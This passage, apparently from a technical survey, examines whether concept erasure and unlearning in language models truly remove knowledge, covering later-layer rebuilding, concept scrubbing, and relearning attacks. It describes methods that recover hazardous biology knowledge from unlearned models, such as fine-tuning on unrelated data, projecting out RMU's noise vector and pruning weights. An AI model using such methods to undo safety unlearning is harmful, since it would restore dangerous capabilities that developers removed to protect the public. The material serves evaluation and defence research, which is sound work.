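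4. Train fresh probes at every layer, including a linear probe, a small neural network and a generative probe. Read the last token, the tokens of the subject's name and an average over the whole text, since erasure at one position may not carry over to another.
5. Repeat the test within subgroups, such as hazardous and harmless texts from biology alone, to detect conditional leakage.
6. Give each probe a control task with invented answers, and report the difference between the two scores.
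7. Run the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set. If no such model exists, use facts that the original model never knew. Report the share retained.
8. Treat a probe that is reliably wrong as a probe that can read the label, and compare its corrected accuracy with a baseline from shuffled labels.
9. Report the number of test facts and the margin of error. With 20 questions, chance alone can move a score by ten points or more.

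## Whether later layers rebuild what was erased

An eraser edits the hidden states at one layer, but the model produces its answer several layers later. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* projected out its probe's direction at one layer of a small model, but part of the signal came back in the layers above. The experiment involved no retraining, so the later layers must have restored the signal within a single forward pass (one run of the model from input to output).

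### How a concept gets past an eraser

Let H be the erased hidden states at every token, Z the concept, and H′ the hidden states a few layers later. The layers in between compute H′ from H alone, so

I(H′; Z) ≤ I(H; Z)

By the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information about Z that wasn't already in it. So if a fresh probe reads Z from H′, then Z was still present in H, and the eraser had removed only the form of it that a linear probe could use.

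The data-processing inequality concerns mutual information, which counts information in any form, however hard to extract. Ravfogel and colleagues note in their paper on log-linear guardedness that the inequality does not generally hold for the information available to a restricted class of probes, such as linear ones. A later layer can therefore make information readable by a linear probe even if no linear probe could read it before.

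The concept may survive in nonlinear form at the same token. In the previous section's four-point example, the label says whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and LEACE changes nothing. Two neurons in the next MLP are enough to make the label linear:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can read the label once the MLP adds the sum to the residual stream along an unused direction. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, report that in the image model DINOv2, LEACE can similarly leave information in the covariances that a quadratic probe recovers. They were also training the model, so their result illustrates how later layers could rebuild erased information but doesn't measure how much a fixed model rebuilds.

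The concept may also survive at individual tokens if the eraser is fitted on averages over tokens. Suppose one coordinate equals m + y at the first of two tokens and m − y at the second, where y is the quantity to erase and m is unrelated to it. The average is m, which has no covariance with y, so the eraser leaves both tokens unchanged. An attention head with weights of 3/4 on the first token and 1/4 on the second then outputs m + y/2, and y is readable again.

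Facts allow an extreme version of the first route. An eraser leaves in place the weights that supply the Lisbon earthquake's year, 1755, and those weights are part of the fixed function that turns H into H′. If a later layer can still identify the earthquake, it can write the date back without violating the inequality, because the event's identity determines its year.

### A measurement in an astronomy model

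The cleanest measurement of this effect comes from AION-1, a transformer that processes data about galaxies instead of text. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examined this model. Its 300-million-parameter version has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP. The model receives a galaxy as 585 tokens, with 576 encoding an image and nine encoding brightness measurements and related data. The study erased spatial extent, a measure of how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a narrow central circle.

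They fitted LEACE on 54,204 galaxies, using the average of the 585 hidden states after block 1, and applied the eraser to every token. The later blocks then ran as usual. At each stage, they trained a fresh linear probe and scored it on 13,551 other galaxies by R², the share of variance the probe explains. As a control, they fitted a second eraser to randomly shuffled values of spatial extent. They also probed for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance and which the model predicts partly from spatial extent.

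| Probe target and stage | No eraser | LEACE | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent, after block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Spatial extent, after block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Spatial extent, end of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| Redshift, after block 1 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift, after block 2's attention | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Redshift, end of encoder | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

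The erasure worked where it was applied, but a single attention layer undid almost all of it. Unlike in some earlier experiments, a poorly fitted eraser can't explain the recovery. With about 70 galaxies for each of the 768 coordinates, the eraser worked almost perfectly on new data.

The erasure still had a lasting effect. The redshift probe had nearly recovered after block 2's attention, but it fell behind again over the following blocks and ended 0.053 below the unedited model. The later blocks probably extract redshift less well from the rebuilt version of spatial extent than from the original. Zhang and colleagues note that their probes don't show whether the model recomputes the original representation or forms a new one.

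Spatial extent is so hard to remove partly because many components carry it. In block 1, the attention head that encoded it best had an R² of 0.767, and a probe on the other eleven heads reached 0.771.

This result is relevant to language models because AION-1, like them, has a residual stream that attention layers and MLPs read from and add to, and because LEACE's guarantee applies to vectors regardless of what they represent. The eraser's guarantee covered only the average over tokens, so attention could still combine the tokens with other weights, as in the two-token example.

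The inference is weaker in other ways. An eraser fitted on individual tokens might leave less information for attention to use. Every token in AION-1's encoder can attend to every other, whereas a token in Llama-2 can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Most importantly, the image shows the galaxy's size, so later layers can measure it again from the image tokens. A prompt about the Lisbon earthquake doesn't contain the year, so later layers can restore it only from a remaining trace or from their own weights.

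### Recovery in a language model

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) ran an earlier version of this test on BERT. It used INLP to remove each word's part of speech at one layer, let the later layers run, and trained a new probe on each. After removal in one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. After removal in the second half of the network, they scored 17 to 46 points below it.

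The pattern reversed when the researchers replaced the probed word with a blank, so that BERT had to infer its part of speech from the context. Removal at the second layer left every later probe with 33% to 42% accuracy, and removal at higher layers did less damage.

A likely explanation is that a visible word almost determines its part of speech. An eraser can remove "noun" from the hidden state of "table", but the state still identifies the word, so later layers can recover its part of speech. When the word is blanked out, those layers have no word to infer it from. A question about the Lisbon earthquake resembles the visible-word case, because the prompt names the event.

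These results are harder to interpret than those for galaxies. Some of the lower probe accuracy may come from INLP's damage to other information rather than from later layers failing to rebuild what was erased. Probes on later layers were occasionally more accurate after the removal than before it, and *Amnesic Probing* warns that its classifiers may rely on features that merely correlate with part of speech.

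### What the choice of a word can reveal

If the concept is erased at the last layer, no later layers can rebuild it, but the model still outputs a word. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed what that word can reveal about the concept.

The first proof covers a classifier that chooses between two labels. Suppose a developer erases gender from the hidden states of biographies and trains a linear classifier to decide whether each person is a nurse or a surgeon. The proof shows that the chosen profession reveals no more about gender than a linear predictor could get directly from the erased hidden state. The classifier divides the space of hidden states with a single boundary, so guessing gender from its decision means making one guess for each side. A linear predictor of gender could use the same boundary to make the same guesses.

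The theorem applies to predictors that express only two levels of confidence, such as 75% and 25%, and assumes that they already do no better than the best constant guess. LEACE does not ensure this. On the four points, a boundary that separates (1, 1) from the other three classifies three of the four correctly. A predictor with those two confidence levels has an average log loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the best constant guess. A choice between two labels can therefore reveal up to 0.31 of the 1 bit in the label even after LEACE.

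A choice among four labels can completely reveal the erased information. In the first section's example, events after 1800 lie in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, and earlier events lie in the other two. Suppose a language model is describing an event and its next word will be one of four. Each word has a weight vector, and the word's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state.

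| Word | Weights | Score at (1, 1), later | Score at (−1, −1), later | Score at (−1, 1), earlier | Score at (1, −1), earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| railway | (3, 3) | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| radio | (−3, −3) | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| musket | (−3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| galleon | (3, −3) | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

Every word has an average score of 0 for later events and 0 for earlier ones, so a linear probe does no better on the scores than on the hidden states. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, giving "railway" 99.5% at (1, 1). The model almost always writes "railway" or "radio" for later events and "musket" or "galleon" for earlier ones, so anyone who reads the word can tell the century.

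The second theorem generalizes this. If straight boundaries divide the hidden states into regions, and each region's points share the same label, some softmax classifier over those regions reveals almost all of the erased label.

They tested the idea on the biographies, after using R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's hidden states. Softmax classifiers with four to eight labels recovered gender perfectly, but these classifiers were trained specifically to do so, so the result shows only that labels that reveal gender exist. In a separate two-label test, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less information about gender than classifiers trained to leak it.

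A language model's head chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the eight labels in this test. But the head was trained to predict text, and nobody appears to have measured how much the model's ordinary word choices reveal about an erased concept.

### Concept scrubbing

The obvious reply to rebuilding is to erase the concept again at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing and carries it out in order:

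1. Run a large sample of labelled text through the model's embedding step, and fit an eraser on the hidden states that enter the first layer.
2. Apply the eraser, and pass the edited hidden states through the first layer.
3. Fit a second eraser on the output, apply it, and pass the result through the second layer.
4. Continue to the last layer, and keep all the erasers in place whenever the model runs.

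Fitting the erasers in this order requires either storing the hidden states of the whole sample, which took up to 500 gigabytes, or recomputing them for every layer. *LEACE* argues that INLP can't be used this way because it removes so many dimensions that applying it at several layers would make the model produce gibberish.

*LEACE* tested scrubbing on part of speech in seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to measure the damage. A separate program supplied the part-of-speech labels. The experiment included a comparison with SAL, the orthogonal eraser from the second section, and two controls. One control erased a random subspace of the same size at every layer, and the other predicted tokens using only how common each one is. The table gives the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better.

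| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Scrubbed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Scrubbed with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The comparison with SAL supports part of this conclusion. SAL removes the same information but does more damage, so using it would have exaggerated the effect.

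The random control is weaker. A random subspace of a dozen or so dimensions holds only a small share of the variation in hidden states with thousands of coordinates, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs may hold much more. Erasing any directions with as much variation at every layer might do similar damage. The shuffled-label eraser in the astronomy study is a stronger control, because fitting to random labels tends to pick out directions in which the hidden states vary a lot.

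Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used scrubbing with a better check on collateral damage. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese and to convert English sentences into logical formulas (semantic parsing). The test sentences had a structure missing from the training data. For instance, in training, phrases such as "in the room" described only the thing being given, but in the test sentences they described the person receiving it.

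They extracted the part of each model that handled the new structure best, which got 91% of the new sentences exactly right in both tasks. They then erased grammatical information, either where phrases begin and end or which word depends on which. Accuracy fell to almost zero except when they removed word dependencies in translation.

To check whether scrubbing had simply broken the models, they trained a probe to translate individual content words, such as nouns and verbs, which requires no grammar. The probe translated every content word correctly in 87.9% of sentences before scrubbing, 83.8% after they removed phrase boundaries, and 89.3% after they removed word dependencies. This is good evidence that scrubbing mainly removed grammar.

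Kumon and Yanaka's evidence that the grammar was gone is less convincing. A fresh linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of the sentences in almost all conditions, and in 9.7% at most. But a probe that gets nine words out of ten right can still fail on nearly every full sentence. LEACE is also designed to make linear probes fail. They infer from the drop in task accuracy that nonlinear traces hardly mattered.

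They also scrubbed narrower concepts, such as the boundaries of phrases that describe a recipient, and accuracy fell much less than when they removed all phrase boundaries. They conclude that the model partly relies on a shortcut that doesn't use this grammar. The model may instead have kept the narrow concept in a form the erasers missed.

### The price of scrubbing, and its gaps

Scrubbing multiplies any damage a single eraser does. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured that damage in 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on the same axis. After LEACE erased B, the network's output for B no longer distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. But the error in reconstructing A rose from 0.020 to 0.044, because removing the axis also removed A.

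A linear map can remove one of two partly overlapping features and keep the other, but only by stretching some vectors. Samanta and colleagues prove that if the cosine of the angle between the features is ρ, the largest stretch is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9. LEACE doesn't have to keep the second feature, so it need not stretch vectors that much. But the bound implies that a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology and keep a nearly parallel harmless feature must either lose the harmless feature or amplify other signals. With scrubbing, the developer faces this choice at every layer.

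Each eraser in the chain also depends on the sample used to fit it. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026), which studied an image network, a probe was still 58.5% to 59.8% accurate on new data after LEACE erasure, compared with about 50% for guessing. The next layer receives the remaining information and can amplify it.

Rounding errors can also leave some of the erased information behind. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* tested an eraser fitted in single precision, the standard number format for much machine-learning work. A probe solved exactly in the same format scored 83% to 96%, while a linear probe trained by gradient descent on the same features scored about 51%. In double precision, the exact probe also scored about 51%. The paper therefore recommends fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with an exact solver.

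Erasers placed only at the input of each transformer block, as in *LEACE*, can also miss a concept that is rebuilt within the block. AION-1 rebuilt spatial extent this way, between the attention layer and the MLP. If a language model does the same, each MLP receives a nearly complete linear copy of the concept, and the next eraser removes it only after the MLP has used it. Preventing this would take an eraser before every attention layer and every MLP, which about doubles the number of edits.

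*LEACE* also applied its erasers just after the normalization step, which rescales each block's input. In models like LLaMA, the residual stream bypasses that step, so these erasers change only the blocks' inputs, and the stream can still carry the concept to the end of the model. An auditor should therefore probe the stream separately.

Nonlinear traces of the concept can survive every eraser in the chain, and removing them would require running the nonlinear erasers described earlier at every layer. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can prevent all nonlinear decoding of the concept without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the hidden state could hold the concept in encrypted form.

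For facts, the model's last step matters most. Suppose a developer erases the year of every event from the input to every block. When the text mentions the Lisbon earthquake, the final block can still retrieve 1755 from its own weights and pass it directly to the head, which outputs it. An eraser between the final block and the head would make each token's average score the same for every year, but the model's choice of token could still reveal the year, as the example of the four words shows.

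## Whether fine-tuning or weight edits bring the knowledge back

An eraser that runs as an extra step leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can remove the eraser and get the year 1755 back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) left ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts) out of their tests, even though it outperforms its rivals, because it is a filter in front of an unchanged model and they don't count that as unlearning.

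The risk is smaller when users can only send queries to a company's servers. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) argues that run-time edits may last longer than weight edits in that setting, particularly if the provider restricts fine-tuning. In the tests below, the attacker is stronger and can change the model's weights or its hidden states.

### Facts in layers that the edit never touched

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact version of the weights claim. Let θ be the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the answer to a question that nobody could guess. The procedure removes the fact if and only if

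I(U(θ); Y) = 0

One example is unlearning whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should look the same, apart from the randomness of training. Probes can't establish this, because hidden states reflect only what the model computes for a particular prompt.

One of their experiments shows that a fact can survive in layers that an edit doesn't change. They fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. The new knowledge therefore had to be in the first half. They then froze the first half and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays stayed at 82%. Fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten birthdays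 brought accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

Practical methods also leave much of the model unchanged. RMU computes its loss from the hidden states at one layer, so the layers above it receive no gradient. The published version updates only that layer and the two before it, so 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers keep their original weights.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. The method trains hazardous knowledge into a few experts and then deletes those experts. Some of the knowledge remains in the other experts and in components the method never updates, such as the attention layers, so the method applies RMU after the deletion.

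A small edit is also easy to reverse. Suppose a method adds the matrix c·ugᵀ to one of the model's weight matrices, where g·h is 1 for the hidden states h of hazardous text and 0 for all others. The edit adds the vector cu to every hazardous hidden state and changes nothing else. Everything the model knows about the subject is then hidden by a shift whose size depends on one number, c, so any training that pushes c back towards zero restores all of it, including facts the training data never mentioned.

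### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Ordinary relearning tests are hard to interpret. If a model answers correctly after fine-tuning on the removed facts, it may have recovered them or simply learned them again. Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on T (RTT), separates the two:

1. Choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, and split them at random into five parts.
2. Unlearn all five parts.
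3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four parts, called T.
4. Measure accuracy on the fifth part, called V.

Since the facts in T don't reveal those in V, any accuracy that returns on V must come from the weights.

They used Llama 3 8B and four datasets: the years of 20th-century events, categories of MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and the invented birthdays. Each part had 157 questions. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the result wouldn't depend on one format. The unlearning methods were RMU, GradDiff, and training on every wrong answer to each question, written out as text. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain data fell by at most 5%.

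They measure the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned during pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method. Unlearning more aggressively didn't lower it much. RMU's recovery rate on the event years remained high even when unlearning was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%.

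The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived because guessing also scores above zero. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%. Guessing gives 25%, and the excess is probably luck, since they report the best result over several learning rates and epochs. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model 61.6%, a recovery rate of 88%. With 31.2% as the baseline instead of zero, the unlearned model has still kept 78% of the knowledge.

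The baseline matters more for the birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers but stayed high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is barely above the score of a model that never knew them. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is superficial and easier to remove. Models also learn TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, so relearning results on TOFU, including those for PARS, may look better than they would on pretrained knowledge.

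A high score on V after retraining on T is strong evidence that the knowledge remained, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not uncover the facts in V.

### RMU's masking noise

RMU has the best record of any method in the earlier sections against probes other than generative ones, and nearly the worst against fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues tested it against both probing and fine-tuning on the same Zephyr model. Their probe was the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to each layer's hidden states and needs no training. They compared RMU with NPO and with DPO (direct preference optimization), which they used to train the model to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original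 model scores 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The ten examples came from WMDP's retain set, which covers general biology, so they taught the model nothing hazardous but were on a related subject. The fine-tuning lowered MMLU accuracy by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models fully recovered the unlearned knowledge. NPO resisted recovery best in every test, but unlearning had already lowered its MMLU accuracy by six points, compared with one for RMU.

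Removing directions from a model's hidden states doesn't change its weights, so any knowledge this recovers was still in the model. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the hidden states of the original and unlearned models. An attacker who has the original model doesn't need to recover knowledge from the unlearned one, but the result still clearly shows that unlearning left the knowledge in place. Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that works without the original model.

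Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, explain why this works. They compared the two Zephyr models on hazardous prompts and found that the hidden states diverge sharply at layer 8, where RMU applies its loss, and become much longer there. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model adds a large, fixed "junk" vector to the residual stream, which turns its output to gibberish. Projecting out two such vectors, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, made the output fluent again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

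Arditi and Chughtai attribute the rest to deeper unlearning. RMU changes only what the affected neurons write to the residual stream, so neurons that once helped answer hazardous questions may now write junk. For biology, though, Łucki and colleagues restored the original accuracy by removing a separate direction at each layer, which suggests that little knowledge was lost.

Because of the noise, a probe can score at chance on a model that still has the knowledge. Each block of the model rescales its input to a standard length before processing it. Suppose an ordinary hidden state has length 10 and the junk vector, perpendicular to it, has length 100. After rescaling, the original content is about a tenth of its usual size, so the later layers process mostly noise. They never retrieve the answer, which leaves little for a probe on those layers to detect. The probe's result is correct for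 those hidden states, but the weights that would produce the answer from a clean input are still there.

The same noise defeats some automated attacks. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) shows that RMU gives uninformative gradients to an attack that searches for prompts to elicit an answer. Łucki and colleagues adapted this search to RMU and raised accuracy to 53.9%. Disruption may also explain some of the success of other methods that add large vectors. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested its own method for this and found that the specific vectors it adds contribute significantly beyond the disruption.

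Li and colleagues had already reported that fine-tuning on the forget set undoes RMU. They designed RMU for models whose weights stay with the developer, who could apply it again after a customer fine-tunes the model.

### Six checkpoints and school mathematics

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher tested six public checkpoints (saved copies) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. The researcher fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much further from biology than WMDP's retain set. The original model scores 73.2% on the biology questions. Two of the checkpoints used ILU, an invariance-based training method meant to keep the knowledge forgotten when someone later fine-tunes the model on another task. IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

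| Method | Biology before | Biology after | Share of loss regained | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

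Fine-tuning on school mathematics can't teach a model virology, so RMU's recovery must come from knowledge that the weights still held. The other rows are less clear. GradDiff's MMLU score rose 30 points from chance level, so the fine-tuning repaired a broken model, which may also explain the rise in its biology score. The two NPO checkpoints wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so their multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret. IDK-AP regained little, but its MMLU score was already low and fell further.

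The researcher also removed directions, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, and read the models' text for questions where this changed the answer. Only 40% of the sampled RMU answers and 47% of those from RMU with ILU had reasoning that supported the correct option. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option or didn't support it.

Among questions that the RMU checkpoint answered correctly both before and after the removal, only 63% of the responses had sound reasoning. Much of the incoherence therefore comes from the checkpoint, and these figures don't mean that half the recovery was false. The samples were also small, apparently about 30 answers per group, since every percentage the researcher gives is a multiple of one thirtieth. That implies a margin of error of nearly 20 points. Still, a multiple-choice score can rise without the model becoming useful to an attacker. Łucki and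 colleagues also saw this when their adapted prompts brought back fluent answers that were often wrong and overconfident.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning tests on unlearned versions of four models and found that collapsed models can appear to resist relearning. Three methods had caused Llama-3.1-8B to collapse, and those versions regained at most 1.2 points. Fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed version of another model without restoring the targeted knowledge. The versions with the best scores before relearning tended to regain the most. For example, Zephyr unlearned with RMU started near chance and regained 27.8 points.

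### Why small updates are enough

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer networks small enough that their knowledge can be read directly from the weights. Each network learned to detect several logical clauses, such as "inputs 3, 7 and 9 are all on". The goal of unlearning was to remove one clause and keep the rest.

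Gradient ascent barely changed the direction of the weights that encode the target clause (a cosine distance of 0.002 at most). Fine-tuning on the target clause brought it back after a median of seven passes over the data, and fine-tuning on only the other clauses brought it back in 46% of runs. During recovery, the weights moved almost entirely back along the path that unlearning had taken. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share features, so training on one clause restores parts of another.

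Kodama and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one using only data without the target clause. Its weights were unrelated to the original ones, and fine-tuning on the other clauses never recovered the target. Fine-tuning on the target itself took 17 passes. Since the distilled network had never been trained on the clause, this is roughly how many passes it takes to learn it from scratch. Relearning after gradient ascent took seven passes, and the difference shows how much the old weights helped. Most relearning tests lack this comparison. Networks this small may behave differently from language models, though, and they leave that question open.

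Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis to sort the directions of the MLPs' outputs by how much the forget-set text varies along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the greatest variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. A simplified model of training predicts this. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction k is about

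1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cT is 0.03, a direction with variance 100 recovers 95% of the way and one with variance 1 only 3%.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes such directions from the weight updates. The table shows their results on WMDP biology, using Deeb and Roger's test. MLP Breaking trains the MLPs' outputs to be perpendicular to their original values.

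| Method | Forget accuracy | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row is the best relearning result in any of these tests, with accuracy close to guessing after the attack and almost no loss on MMLU. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU improves the result by another 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error for a test set like Deeb and Roger's, and MCU hardly helps without CIR. The benefit of adding MCU was clearer on cybersecurity, where accuracy after relearning was 37.2% with CIR alone and 31.6% with both. Sharpness-aware training (the SAM method from the PARS comparison) helped inconsistently.

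Some small changes to the weights restore much less forgotten knowledge than fine-tuning does. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning?*, a small project on one 1-billion-parameter model and the TOFU benchmark, found that no standard form of compression fully restored the forgotten answers, and the strongest recovery was 42%.

### Defences against relearning

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise to withstand an attacker who fine-tunes a released model on harmful data. Its loss has one term that keeps performance on harmless text, one that raises the loss on harmful text, and one that pushes the hidden states of harmful text towards random noise. At each layer, the noise term uses maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that LEOPARD uses to match classes.

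In a test of the RepNoise defence, Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and its responses were scored for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the strength of the attack. With RepNoise, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, the defence usually failed, with scores as high as 0.77. Freezing the first ten layers during the defence training made it useless, with scores of 0.72 to 0.73, while freezing layers 20 to 31 made no difference. A defence that changes only the last layers is therefore unlikely to stop this kind of attack.

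Rosati and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless text, using hidden states averaged over all tokens. The probes were significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original or on the model trained without noise, and a later attack didn't raise their accuracy. This is limited evidence that the defense held, because attacking the undefended model didn't raise the probe's accuracy either, although the model became far more harmful. The probe could already tell harmful from harmless text in the undefended model before the attack, which changed how the model used that information.

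Higher learning rates, more data or a different set of harmful questions can defeat RepNoise, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. Deeb and Roger ran their test on a RepNoise model, searched extensively over training settings, and matched the accuracy they got from fine-tuning the original model.

On the six checkpoints, RMU regained 92% of its lost accuracy after mathematics training, but 61% when combined with invariance-based training (ILU). ILU gave no protection against removing directions, which restored 61% of the lost accuracy with ILU and 57% without it. That fits the noise account, because training the junk vector to survive fine-tuning doesn't stop anyone from projecting it out. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studies a different defence in image classifiers, regularizing the weights during unlearning.

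*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* starts from the idea that unlearning installs a single shared inhibitor, like the number c above. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) try to create several. They split the forget set into parts A, B and C and train in stages:

1. Unlearn A while retaining B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage has to suppress A without affecting B or C, so it should create an inhibitor specific to A. An attacker who makes the model relearn B removes the later inhibitors but leaves the one for A in place.

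In a toy classification task with two parts, A and B, relearning B after ordinary unlearning raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A still restored B almost completely (96%), so layering protected A but not B. In tests on Zephyr with WMDP, MMLU and event years, layered RMU showed the same one-way protection, while layered SimNPO gave weaker but more symmetric protection.

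The order of the parts therefore matters, and a developer would presumably put the most dangerous facts first. An attacker who already knows some facts from the first part can still recover the others. Qian and colleagues also found a stronger attack, fine-tuning on raw text about the subject instead of multiple-choice questions. It raised recovery by an average of 5% for ordinary RMU, and by 10% for layered RMU when the model was fine-tuned on later parts and tested on earlier ones. Tests that use only multiple-choice questions, as Deeb and Roger's did, may therefore underestimate what an attacker could recover.

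### Does a weaker probe signal predict slower relearning?

A probe at chance doesn't guarantee that a model will relearn slowly, so unreadable hidden states may not mean that the weights hold less knowledge. Among the three methods that Łucki and colleagues tested, RMU left the least knowledge readable with the logit lens, but the RMU model recovered the most after fine-tuning. DPO left the most readable, and its model recovered the second most. Three methods are too few to establish a trend, but the RMU result is enough to serve as a counterexample.

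RepNoise provides the best evidence that making knowledge harder to decode also makes it harder to relearn, because its noise term lowered probe accuracy and made the model resist moderate fine-tuning attacks. But the evidence covers only a handful of models, and the noise may slow training for reasons unrelated to the probe's label. After unlearning with PARS, which trains against generative probes, models relearned less of the MUSE news articles than with competing methods, but PARS did no better than NPO on TOFU.

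Broader measures of the hidden states do somewhat better. Goel and colleagues' measure of residual knowledge correlated with the success of two attacks on unlearned models. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested the link to relearning directly, using a score called J-Access for how accessible the removed knowledge still is inside the model. Across unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and the amount of knowledge that returned was 0.35, or 0.33 after controlling for the models' behaviour and usefulness. The score correlated more strongly, at −0.70, with the number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring the knowledge back. An internal measurement therefore seems to predict how quickly knowledge will return better than how much will return.

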